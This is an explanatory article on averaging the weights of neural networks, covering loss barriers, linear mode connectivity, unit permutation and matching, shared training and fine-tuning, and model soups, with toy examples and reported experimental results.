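# Averaging the Weights of Neural Networks: When It Works and When Units Must First Be Matched

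## What does it mean to average two networks, and how is the result judged?

Weight averaging combines trained neural networks into a single network of the same size. A trained network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. If two networks have the same shape, their lists have the same length, and one can average the first number in each list, then the second, and so on. The new list is a complete set of weights for a network of that shape, although nobody has trained that network. Engineers use weight averaging to merge several versions of a model so that they only have to run one, and to pool copies that different machines have trained on different data.

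An averaged network usually works when the two original networks started from the same pretrained network, but usually doesn't when they started from different random weights. In the second case, it can help to reorder the internal units of one network to match those of the other before averaging. Researchers call this step "alignment", a term also used, in an unrelated sense, for making AI systems behave as intended.

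### A small network and its training

Take a classifier for handwritten digits. Its input x is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and behind the input sits a hidden layer of, say, 512 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that image. The output layer then forms ten weighted sums of the 512 activations, one score per digit, and the highest score gives the predicted label:

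z = σ(W₁x + b₁), scores = W₂z + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases. Biases are usually counted as weights, which gives this small network 407,050 weights in total. It is a feedforward network because the computation runs in one direction, from input to output. Deeper networks have more hidden layers, each taking in the previous layer's activations. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image and have channels instead of single neurons. The word "unit" refers to either a neuron or a channel.

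Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are bad. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy. The softmax function turns the network's scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the cross-entropy for an image is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Accuracy, the share of images labeled correctly, is a cruder measure.

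Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights. At each step, it computes how the loss on a small batch of examples would change with each weight, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines the initial weights, the order of the examples, and any random cropping or flipping of the images. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) varied only the data order by training two copies of a network, with identical starting weights, on differently shuffled data.

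Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that it starts from weights found by earlier training, called pretraining (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Model soups*). Two people who fine-tune the same pretrained network therefore share their starting weights, and the seed mainly determines the data order.

### The line between two networks

Call the two trained networks A and B, the endpoint networks, and let the same letters stand for their lists of weights. Linear interpolation gives a family of networks

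N(λ) = (1 − λ)A + λB

where the mixing share λ runs from 0, which is A, to 1, which is B. At λ = ½ every weight is the plain average of its two counterparts, and that network is the midpoint. It helps to picture each weight as a coordinate. Every network is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has weights, the loss is the height of the ground at that point, and N(λ) traces a straight walk from A to B.

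A toy example shows how averaging two accurate networks can produce an inaccurate one. Suppose a network has one hidden unit and no biases, so its output is v · ReLU(w · x), and its task is to multiply a positive input by five. Network A has w = 1 and v = 5, and network B has w = 5 and v = 1, so both do this exactly. Their average has w = 3 and v = 3, so it multiplies the input by nine. For an input of 1, its squared error is 16, while A and B have zero error. This happens because the output depends on the product of the weights in successive layers, and the product of two averages is generally not the average of two products.

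### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

One could instead run both networks on each input and average their outputs. This is an ensemble, and in the toy case it returns the correct answer. For classifiers, cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so an ensemble that averages the scores never has a higher loss than the average of its members' losses, a guarantee that weight averaging lacks.

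An ensemble, which averages the outputs of k networks, needs k times the memory and computation of one network each time it is used. A weight average needs only as much as a single network, however many went into it. Wortsman and colleagues compared the two on 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on pairs of images and texts. On the ImageNet image classification benchmark, the best single version scored 80.38%, the ensemble 81.19% and the average of all the versions' weights 79.97%. On five further test sets whose images differ in style or source from the training images, the weight average did best, scoring 51.45% against 50.77% for the ensemble and 47.83% for the best single version.

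### Two definitions of the loss barrier

The usual yardstick for the line from A to B is the loss barrier, the largest rise in loss along it. The literature has two versions, which differ in what they count the rise from. Frankle and colleagues subtract the plain mean of the endpoints. They wrote the definition for the error rate, and later authors carried it over to the loss L:

mean form: max over λ of L(N(λ)) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

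Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtract a combination weighted by the mixing share:

weighted form: max over λ of { L(N(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(A) + λL(B)] }

If A and B have the same loss, the two forms agree. In an invented example where the losses differ, A has a loss of 0.20 and B has a loss of 0.60.

| Mixing share λ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Mean form | Weighted form |
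|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rises evenly | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Loss bulges upwards | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

In both rows the highest loss on the line is B's own, 0.60, and the mean of the endpoints' losses is 0.40, so the mean form gives 0.20 each time. The weighted form gives zero for the even rise and 0.15 for the bulge, where the largest difference is at the midpoint: the loss there is 0.55, and the weighted mean of the endpoints' losses is 0.40. The mean form never falls below half the gap between the endpoints' losses, because the endpoints lie on the line. Entezari and colleagues preferred the weighted form for this reason. The mean form remains in use. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), for example, uses it, but states it only for endpoints of roughly equal loss. The choice hardly matters for two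 networks from one training recipe, but it does matter when one of them had less training or different data.

Neither form can be negative. The weighted form is therefore zero whether the line is flat or dips, so it doesn't show when the midpoint is better than both endpoints. Wortsman and colleagues instead used a signed measure, the midpoint's accuracy minus the mean of the endpoints' accuracies.

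Researchers can measure error at only some of the points on the line. Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 evenly spaced points and treated a rise in error of less than two percentage points as no barrier. Entezari and colleagues evaluated only the midpoint, because its value differed from the maximum by less than 0.0001 in their experiments. The result can also depend on whether error is measured on training or test data. Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained Inception-v3, a large image classifier, and finished training the copies separately. They found no barrier on test images if the copying happened 16% of the way through training or later, but they found one on training images whichever copying point they tried.

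### When loss and accuracy disagree

Barriers in loss and in accuracy are different measurements with different scales. *FedGuCci* (2024) points out that an accuracy barrier lies between 0 and 1, while a loss barrier has no upper limit. The two measurements can also give opposite results.

If a midpoint's scores are all shrunk by the same factor, its accuracy is unchanged but its loss can rise. Suppose a network gives scores of 4 and 2 to two classes, and the first is correct. Softmax gives that class a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.13. If both scores shrink to a quarter, 1 and 0.5, the predicted label is the same, but the probability falls to 0.62 and the loss rises to 0.47. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that the midpoints of very wide networks kept their accuracy while their loss stayed high. They therefore measured the loss after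 temperature calibration, which rescales all the scores by one constant chosen to minimise the loss. The calibrated loss ignores confidence that is uniformly too high or too low, but still rises if the midpoint ranks the classes badly. For a fair comparison the endpoints must be calibrated too, so Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, fit a separate constant at every point on the line. The calibrated loss is a suitable measure for someone who only needs labels, and also for someone who relies on the probabilities, provided they apply the same rescaling when they use the network.

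The loss can also make the midpoint look better than it is. An endpoint that labels 95 images in 100 correctly, with near certainty, but gives the right answer a probability of only 0.001 on the other five has an average loss of about 0.35. A midpoint that gets 92 right, with a probability of 0.9, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 on the other eight has a loss of about 0.19. Its loss is much lower despite the extra mistakes because those mistakes are less confident. Ainsworth and colleagues merged networks that had trained on separate datasets and got a lower test loss than either parent, but not a higher accuracy. In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), some interpolated networks had a lower loss than both endpoints, yet there was still a bump in the loss along the line, with a drop in accuracy. The researchers measured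 such bumps from the low points in the loss curve, since measuring from the endpoints would have hidden them.

Accuracy can also rise and fall along the line. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) matched the units of pairs of ResNet-20 image classifiers, sixteen times wider than the standard version, before interpolating between them. A tenth of the way from either endpoint, accuracy was on average 0.18 percentage points higher than at that endpoint, and it then fell towards the midpoint. The gain is tiny but consistent, and testing only the midpoint would miss it.

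### Linear mode connectivity and basins

Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the loss barrier between them is close to zero. A "mode" is a trained solution with low loss. The cutoff for "close" is a convention, like the two-point allowance above, so the strength of a connectivity claim depends on the tolerance and metric used.

Researchers often say that such a pair lies in the same basin, using the word loosely for any low-loss region of weight space. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) defines a basin more strictly as a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The loss at a typical point must be close to the region's average, and a small random step outwards from the region's edge must, on average, raise the loss clearly above that average. If the loss stays flat along the line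 between two networks, that is good evidence that they share a basin, but it tests only one line through a region with perhaps millions of dimensions.

Neyshabur and colleagues required straight lines because allowing curves would make the idea trivial. In the toy case, the loss stays at zero if one moves from A to B along the curve where w times v equals 5. In 2018 Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, and, independently, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found curved paths of nearly constant low loss between full-sized networks trained from different random weights. Such a path does not imply low loss at the midpoint of the straight line, which lies off the curve. For VGG-16, an image classifier, Garipov and colleagues measured a test error of up to 90% at that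 midpoint, which is no better than guessing on a task with ten classes.

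## Why does averaging networks trained from different seeds fail?

The poor performance that Garipov and colleagues measured at the midpoint is typical of networks trained from different random seeds. The main reason is that a hidden unit's position in its layer is arbitrary. Two networks can learn much the same things but store them in different positions, so averaging combines unrelated weights. The networks also don't learn exactly the same things, which is a separate problem and hard to fix.

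### How badly unmatched midpoints do

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) describes a method in which many devices train copies of one model on their own data and a server averages the copies. To test averaging, the researchers trained pairs of handwritten-digit classifiers, each network on its own small dataset, and measured the loss at 50 points along the line through each pair's weights. The average of two networks that had started from different random weights was a bad model, but when both had started from the same random weights, the average had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network.

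Averaging fails more clearly for larger image classifiers. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) reports test accuracies for pairs of networks trained with different initial weights, data order and random image changes. In the ImageNet row, an answer is correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

| Network | Task | Guessing | Endpoints (mean) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
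| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 87.27% | 10.54% |
| VGG-11, 8 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88.20% | 10.45% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 69.21% | 1.61% |
| ResNet-20, 8 times wider | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 78.77% | 14.00% |
| ResNet-18, 4 times wider | ImageNet, top five | 0.5% | 92.17% | 0.64% |

The outputs of these networks combine without trouble. Averaging the scores of the two standard VGG-11 networks, instead of their weights, gives 89.65%.

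Other experiments have found milder failures. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, measured 60.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the midpoint of two standard-width VGG-11 networks, compared with 86.72% for the original networks. On MNIST digits, the accuracy of networks with three hidden layers of 512 units fell only from 97.58% to 93.42%. On Fashion-MNIST, which has clothing images in the same format, it fell from 87.87% to 72.51%, with large differences between pairs of networks.

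Part of the gap between the two VGG-11 results probably comes from batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using a mean and variance recorded during training. These recorded values don't fit the averaged network. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai recomputed them for every midpoint, while *Harmony in Diversity* recomputed them only for the ResNets. Width also matters. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 at 32 times the standard width, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai's midpoint scored 61.43%, while the endpoints scored 74.49%.

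When an averaged network's accuracy is near chance, its loss can show whether it is unsure or confidently wrong. *Model Merging* (2026) gives a test loss barrier of 8.37 for unmatched pairs of wide ResNets on CIFAR-100. A network that assigned the same probability to all 100 classes would have a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, so some of the networks interpolated between these pairs are confidently wrong.

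### Reordering the units leaves the output unchanged

In the small network from the previous section, z = σ(W₁x + b₁) and scores = W₂z + b₂. Row i of W₁ and entry i of b₁ belong to hidden unit i, and column i of W₂ holds the output layer's weights for that unit. If a unit's row, bias and column move together to another position, each score is still the sum of the same 512 terms in a different order.

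The same argument works in matrix form. A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros everywhere else, so multiplying a list by P reorders its entries. Multiplying by the transpose Pᵀ puts them back, which means that PᵀP is the identity matrix. Now define a second network by

W₁′ = PW₁, b₁′ = Pb₁, W₂′ = W₂Pᵀ, b₂′ = b₂

The function σ acts on each entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it: σ(Pu) = Pσ(u). Therefore, for every input x,

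z′ = σ(PW₁x + Pb₁) = Pσ(W₁x + b₁) = Pz

scores′ = W₂PᵀPz + b₂ = W₂z + b₂ = scores

In a deeper network each hidden layer ℓ has its own permutation, and its weights become P_ℓ W_ℓ Pᵀ_(ℓ−1). The input and output keep their order, because every pixel and every label has a fixed meaning. ResNets have a little less freedom because all the layers whose outputs are added together must share the same ordering, as Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) point out in *REPAIR*.

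A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10^1166. Ainsworth and colleagues count about 10^35160 orderings for VGG-16 and 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Each ordering is a different point in weight space, except in the rare case that units are identical, and all of these points have exactly the same loss.

Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024) note in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* that linearly interpolating between two permuted copies of one trained network tends to encounter a high loss barrier. Both copies compute the same function, so a difference in the order of their units is enough to cause the barrier.

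### The seed determines the ordering

Ordinary training does not favor any ordering of a layer's units over another. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) traces this to random initialization and gradient descent. The usual initialization draws the weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so every reordering of a set of initial weights is as likely as the original. Gradient descent then preserves the ordering. If the initial units are shuffled but the training examples and their sequence stay the same, the shuffled network has the same loss as the original, and its gradient is the original gradient in shuffled order. Each step therefore leaves it a shuffled copy of the original, and training ends at a shuffled copy of the same solution. All orderings of that solution are equally likely, and the seed, which sets the initial weights, determines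 which one training reaches.

The units of two networks are therefore very unlikely to line up by chance. A random reordering leaves, on average, one item in its original place, however many items there are. Even if two layers of 512 units had learned identical features, only about one unit would be in the same position as its counterpart.

Measurements agree with this. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compares pre-training runs that differ only in their seed. Units in the same position had a median cosine similarity between −0.0004 and 0.0042, where 1 means that two units' activations are proportional across inputs and 0 means that they are unrelated. The layers as wholes were still very similar, scoring 0.88 to 0.99 on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure from 0 to 1 that compares which inputs produce similar activations in each layer and ignores the order of the units.

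Bürgin and colleagues also trained networks whose units were not interchangeable. They fixed some of the weights in each layer to random constants, using the same constants in every run, so that a given feature could develop with smaller weights at a particular position than elsewhere. When the constants were large, separately trained digit classifiers averaged well without any reordering, and ResNets did so to some degree. When the same weights were fixed at zero, the barrier stayed as high as it did for ordinary networks. Averaging improved because each feature had a consistent position across runs, and making the units formally different was not enough.

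### A worked example with two units

A network with two hidden units and no biases can compute the absolute value of a number, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). Network A does this with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1). Network B is the same network with its units swapped, so its input weights are (−1, 1) and its output weights are still (1, 1).

At mixing share λ the input weights are (1 − 2λ, 2λ − 1), and the interpolated network computes |1 − 2λ| · |x|. A quarter of the way from A to B, the output is half of what it should be. At the midpoint both input weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every x. Swapping B's units back makes it identical to A, and the average is then exact.

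Matched units in real networks are never identical, but in this example their order matters far more than their exact weights. Suppose B, with its units swapped back, has input weights (0.8, −1.25) and output weights (1.25, 0.8). It still computes |x|, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 for each unit. Its midpoint with A has input weights (0.9, −1.125) and output weights (1.125, 0.9), which gives 1.0125|x|, an error of 1.25%. Without the swap, averaging this B with A gives a network that outputs 0 for positive x and 0.225|x| for negative x.

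The small error comes from a second symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying a unit's input weights by a positive number c and dividing its output weights by c leaves the function unchanged. Averaging two copies of a unit that differ by such a factor multiplies the unit's contribution by (2 + c + 1/c)/4, which is 1.0125 for c = 0.8, 1.125 for c = 2 and 1.8 for c = 5. The factor of 1.8 is why the toy network in the previous section multiplied its input by nine instead of five.

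Reordering doesn't remove these differences in scale. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), averages of small convolutional networks trained on separate CIFAR-10 subsets improved further when the researchers rescaled the units as well as reordering them, especially late in training.

In larger networks the next layer adds to the damage. Suppose that the midpoint's hidden activations are roughly the average of the endpoints' activations, ½(zᴬ + zᴮ). This ignores the kink in ReLU, which did the harm in the |x| example. The averaged output weights then produce

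¼(W₂ᴬzᴬ + W₂ᴮzᴮ + W₂ᴬzᴮ + W₂ᴮzᴬ)

If the units of A and B are the same and in the same order, all four terms are equal and the result is correct. If they are out of order, the last two terms apply A's output weights to B's units and B's output weights to A's units. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai call this interference. The first two terms, which are still meaningful, have only half the weight they would have in an ensemble.

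Rescaling the activations doesn't make up for unmatched units. When Jordan and colleagues rescaled the activations of interpolated networks without first matching their units, it helped near the endpoints, but networks near the midpoint also needed their units matched.

### The same features in different places, or different features

A unit's feature is the input pattern it responds to. In the |x| example, A and B had the same two features, so swapping the units repaired the average. Reordering units can't help in the same way if the networks solve the task with different features.

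For inputs between −1 and 1, |x| also equals 2·relu(x) − relu(x + 1) + 1. A network that computes |x| this way shares the unit relu(x) with A, but its other unit is different. Its two units can be ordered in only two ways. If the shared units are in the same position, the midpoint with A computes 1.5·relu(x) + 0.5, which gives 2 instead of 1 at x = 1. In the other ordering, the midpoint outputs 0.5 for every x. Neither ordering gives a usable average, even though both networks compute |x| exactly on this range.

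Trained networks seem to lie between these two extremes. Jordan and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and paired their first-layer filters by the correlation between activations. Some pairs looked almost identical, while other filters had no close match. Across the networks they studied, paired units typically had a correlation of only about 0.4.

*Harmony in Diversity* reports the correlations between all the units of two wide ResNet-20 networks, A and B. The highest correlations were fairly large but never close to 1, and several units in B often correlated well with the same unit in A. If every unit in A had one true counterpart in B, each would have one correlation near 1 and the rest near 0. The results suggest that a feature that A computes in one unit can be spread over several units in B. Two units in A may also correlate most with the same unit in B, and a one-to-one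 pairing can match only one of them to it. Between 25% and 50% of A's units were paired with a unit other than the one they correlated with most.

Mixing B's units, rather than only reordering them, can describe such relationships better, but it can also change B's own function. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so applying a general mixture before ReLU doesn't give the same result as applying it after. Reordering and positive rescaling are safe because they give the same result before or after ReLU. High CKA scores like those in *Learned, Then Lost* don't show whether reordering is enough, since CKA is also unaffected by rotations that blend every unit with every other. Two layers can carry nearly the same information without a one-to-one match between their units.

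It is hard to prove that two networks have different features. Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, removed the barrier between wide networks by reordering units, but found no reordering that removed it for narrower ones. They took this as a sign that the two solutions are "genuinely different". Ainsworth and colleagues also failed to connect narrow networks, but cautioned that their search could have missed a good ordering among the many possible ones, and that some symmetry other than reordering might explain the failure. They did construct solutions that no reordering can connect, but not by ordinary training.

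## Why can networks that share part of their training often be averaged directly?

Two networks that share the first part of their training mostly learn the same features in the same unit positions. Each unit has begun to specialize by the time the runs separate, and it tends to keep its role in both networks. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give this as the reason fine-tuned networks merge so much better than independently trained ones.

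### Copying a partly trained network

Frankle and colleagues tested how much shared training two networks need. They trained one network for k steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random changes to the images, a procedure now known as spawning. They measured the error along the line between the finished copies. At k = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. If k is the last step of training, the copies are identical and the barrier is zero. The question is how small k can be without creating a barrier.

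How much training the copies must share depends on the network and the task. The table gives the point in training from which the copies had no barrier in test error, using the two-point allowance. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Network | Task | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | none |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% (1,000 steps) |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% (2,000 steps) |
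| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% (28 epochs) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% (18 epochs) |

For LeNet, a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, the error between copies made at k = 0 rose by less than one percentage point. For the other four networks, it rose to the level of random guessing, even though the copies had started from identical weights. The digit classifiers in the 2016 work on federated averaging had also needed only shared random starting weights, but that finding evidently doesn't hold for harder tasks.

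Two copies that start from identical weights have their units in the same order, but this does not ensure that they can be averaged directly after training. The random starting weights barely determine which feature each unit will learn. During the first few percent of training, seeing examples in a different order can apparently push the same unit towards different features in the two copies.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern by itself. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16, training the copies for a full-length run however late they were made. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the pattern comes from the state of the network when the runs separate.

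The lottery ticket hypothesis in the paper's title is the conjecture that a randomly initialized network contains a sparse subnetwork, with most weights removed, that could be trained alone to full accuracy. In the paper's experiments, the sparsest subnetworks reached full accuracy only when two copies of the same subnetwork, trained on differently ordered data, were linearly connected.

### Fine-tuning from one pretrained network

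Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are an extreme case of shared training, because they have a long earlier run in common. Neyshabur and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick drawings of everyday objects. They also trained networks on the same tasks from random weights. Pairs fine-tuned from the same pretrained network had no barrier between them, and some weighted averages of a pair did slightly better than either network. Pairs trained from random weights had clear barriers, even when both started from the same random weights.

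The fine-tuned pairs also passed the strict test for sharing a basin. For photographs, the region they span had a mean test error of 21.1%, and points inside it differed from that mean by at most 0.38 percentage points on average.

Fine-tuned networks also end up closer together. Song and Zheng give a standard bound that connects distance to the loss at the midpoint:

L(midpoint) − ½[L(A) + L(B)] ≤ (K/8) · ‖A − B‖²

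Here ‖A − B‖ is the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights, and K limits how sharply the loss can curve. For photographs, the distance was 193 between two fine-tuned networks and 815 between two networks trained from random weights, so the bound is about 18 times tighter for the fine-tuned pair if K is the same. For X-rays, the distances were 200 and 255, so the bound is only 1.6 times tighter, yet the networks trained from random weights still had a barrier. Distance therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the shape of the loss between the two networks matters too.

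Later work has confirmed the basic result many times. For example, Buades and Lisani (2026), in *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, averaged the weights of two publicly available CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two models had accuracies of 78.20% and 78.40%, and their plain average scored 78.97%. The average also beat both models on three test sets of unusual images.

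Networks with a shared start can remain linearly connected even when their training runs differ in more than data order. *Self-Soupervision* (Fuller, Green and Shelhamer, 2026) lists the known cases, in which the runs use different learning rates and other training settings, different labeled datasets in an intermediate stage, different rewards, or different adversarial attacks.

In their own experiment, the researchers trained four copies of one pretrained image network for five epochs, each with a different self-supervised method, which learns from images without labels. One method reconstructs hidden parts of an image, and another learns to give two altered versions of an image similar internal representations. After ten more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on labeled images, they tested 64 mixtures of the four networks on eight test sets. On every test set, the best network was a mixture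 and the worst was one of the four originals.

Longer fine-tuning weakens the connection. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports a loss barrier between language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that restricts each layer's update to a simple, low-rank form. The barrier grew with the length of fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference length. A barrier of that size is moderate but not close to zero. Some fine-tuned networks have larger barriers between them, mainly after training with high learning rates.

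### Why the average can beat both networks

The absence of a barrier means only that averaging does little harm. Comparing the midpoint with an ensemble shows why averaging often helps.

Let M be the midpoint and let d be half the difference between the endpoints' weights, d = ½(B − A). Then A = M − d and B = M + d. Write f(W) for a score that the network with weights W gives to some fixed input. If d is small, a second-order Taylor expansion around M gives

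f(M + d) ≈ f(M) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

f(M − d) ≈ f(M) − g·d + ½ dᵀHd

where g contains the slope of the score with respect to each weight, and H contains the second derivatives. The slope terms cancel in the average:

½[f(A) + f(B)] ≈ f(M) + ½ dᵀHd

The ensemble and the midpoint therefore differ only by a term that is quadratic in d, while the endpoints differ by about 2g·d, which is linear in d. Halving d halves the difference between the endpoints but shrinks the gap between the ensemble and the midpoint to a quarter. When the endpoints are close enough, the midpoint behaves almost like an ensemble but needs only the computation of a single network.

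The toy network that multiplies its input by w · v illustrates this. Its endpoints, with weights (1, 5) and (5, 1), both multiply by five. Here d is (2, −2), and the midpoint multiplies by nine, an error of four. The weights (2, 2.5) and (2.5, 2) also multiply by five, but their d is (0.25, −0.25), which is eight times smaller. Their midpoint multiplies by 5.0625, so the error is 0.0625, which is 64 times smaller.

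The expansion assumes that the score varies smoothly with the weights. In a ReLU network, this is true for a given input as long as no unit switches on or off between A and B, so the approximation gets worse as A and B move apart and more units switch.

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, made this argument for networks collected at different points in a single training run. They found that the predicted probabilities of successive networks differed by 0.126 on average, while those of the averaged network and the ensemble differed by 0.079. In spawned pairs, the hidden-layer activations of the midpoint network are also nearly proportional to the average of the endpoints' activations, a property called layerwise linear feature connectivity (LLFC).

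Resembling an ensemble is useful only if the ensemble is better than its members. Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out when that is the case for squared error. For the average of n networks from separate runs of the same kind, the expected error is approximately

bias² + (1/n) · variance + ((n − 1)/n) · covariance

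plus a term that grows with the squared distance between the networks. The bias is the error that all such runs have in common. The variance measures how much one run's prediction strays from the average prediction of all runs, and the covariance measures how far two runs stray together. Suppose the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.5. Averaging five networks reduces the sum of the last two terms from 1 to 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If all the runs strayed in exactly the same way, the covariance would be 1 and averaging would gain nothing.

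The formula also suggests that averaging helps most when test images look different from the training images. Ramé and colleagues argue that variance grows in this case because the training data constrain the predictions less. Averaging doesn't help when the relationship between images and labels has changed, because that produces bias, which all the networks share.

Squared error is not the usual loss for classifiers, and Wortsman and colleagues derived a comparison for cross-entropy. At the midpoint it becomes

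L(midpoint) − L(ensemble) ≈ ⅛ (β²V − C)

C is the curvature of the loss along the line from A to B. V measures how unevenly the two endpoints' scores differ across the labels, giving more weight to labels to which the midpoint assigns higher probability. β is the temperature calibration constant. V can only favor the ensemble, but it is small if the endpoints are similar or the midpoint is confident. If the loss along the line is bowl-shaped, C is positive and favors the midpoint, which can then beat the ensemble. The formula generally gave the right sign when the researchers left out networks trained at the highest learning rate, which had moved far from their starting point.

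### Model soups

People who fine-tune a network usually try many training settings, keep the version with the highest accuracy and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging the versions' weights instead. They call the averaged network a model soup and the networks that go into it ingredients.

A uniform soup averages all the networks. A greedy soup starts with the network that is most accurate on held-out images and tries adding the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average's accuracy on those images doesn't fall. The greedy soup therefore can't do worse than the best single network on the held-out images, though it could on new ones.

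The researchers made greedy soups from three large image networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Pretrained network | Versions | Ingredients kept | Gain over the best version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72 | 5 | 0.7 |
| ALIGN | 12 | 5 | 0.5 |
| ViT-G | 58 | 14 | 0.2 |

The choice of recipe mattered for CLIP. On ImageNet, the greedy soup reached 81.03%, close to the ensemble, while the uniform soup had fallen short of the best version. On the five test sets with different styles or sources of image, the greedy soup scored 50.75%, slightly less than the uniform soup. ViT-G gained only 0.2 points, but this set a new ImageNet record of 90.94%.

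Gains were less consistent for text. Greedy soups drawn from 32 fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT per task beat the best version on two of four classification tasks and matched it on the other two. For another language model, T5, soups gained between 0.1 and 1.4 points. An ensemble's probabilities are also usually better calibrated than those of its members, an advantage that soups lack.

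Fuller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. On ordinary ImageNet images, a uniform soup of versions with different learning rates scored 79.12%, barely above the best ingredient's 79.05% and a full point below an ensemble. On images with artificial corruptions such as noise and blur, the soup scored 30.91%, against 28.74% for the best ingredient and 30.04% for the ensemble. Adding ingredients from the four self-supervised methods raised the soup's score on the corrupted images to 32.34%. The gains were largest on the corrupted images, as the formula of Ramé and colleagues predicts.

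### How different do the ingredients have to be?

The Taylor expansion above also applies to the loss. If H now holds the second derivatives of the loss, the mean loss of A and B exceeds the midpoint's loss by about ½ dᵀHd. *UnlearningSoup* (2026), which uses soups to remove unwanted knowledge from language models, extends this to any number of ingredients and shows that a soup's loss is lower than the average loss of its ingredients by exactly their diversity. Averaging identical ingredients gains nothing, and a difference between ingredients matters only if the loss curves in that direction.

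This gain is relative to the average member, not the best one. In a bowl-shaped region, a soup of one good and one poor network performs better than the two do on average, but it can still be worse than the good network.

Changing only the random seed may not provide enough diversity. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports soups made from four fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seeds. Soups of two gained 0.4 points over their members (95% interval −0.2 to +0.9), and the soup of all four gained 0.3 points (−0.6 to +1.3). Both intervals include zero, so the results show no measurable benefit or harm. The test had only 743 items, too few to detect gains as small as those in the table above.

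Wortsman and colleagues measured diversity by the angle between two fine-tuning updates, the changes from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. Pairs whose updates were closer to a right angle gained more from averaging, and varying the learning rate or image augmentation produced wider angles. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, found the same pattern in language models. Across pairs of runs that started from one checkpoint, the correlation between how closely their updates aligned and the gain from interpolation was −0.80.

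Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, reached the opposite conclusion. They merged all 2,415 pairs among 70 of the fine-tuned CLIP networks. Many merged networks performed worse than the better network in the pair, and the consistent gains came from pairs with well-aligned updates.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Huang and colleagues used only runs whose training loss was within 1% of a reference run, so none of their networks was poor. The 70 CLIP networks came from a broad search over training settings. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared each merged network with the better of its two parents, a standard that is hard to meet if the other parent is much worse.

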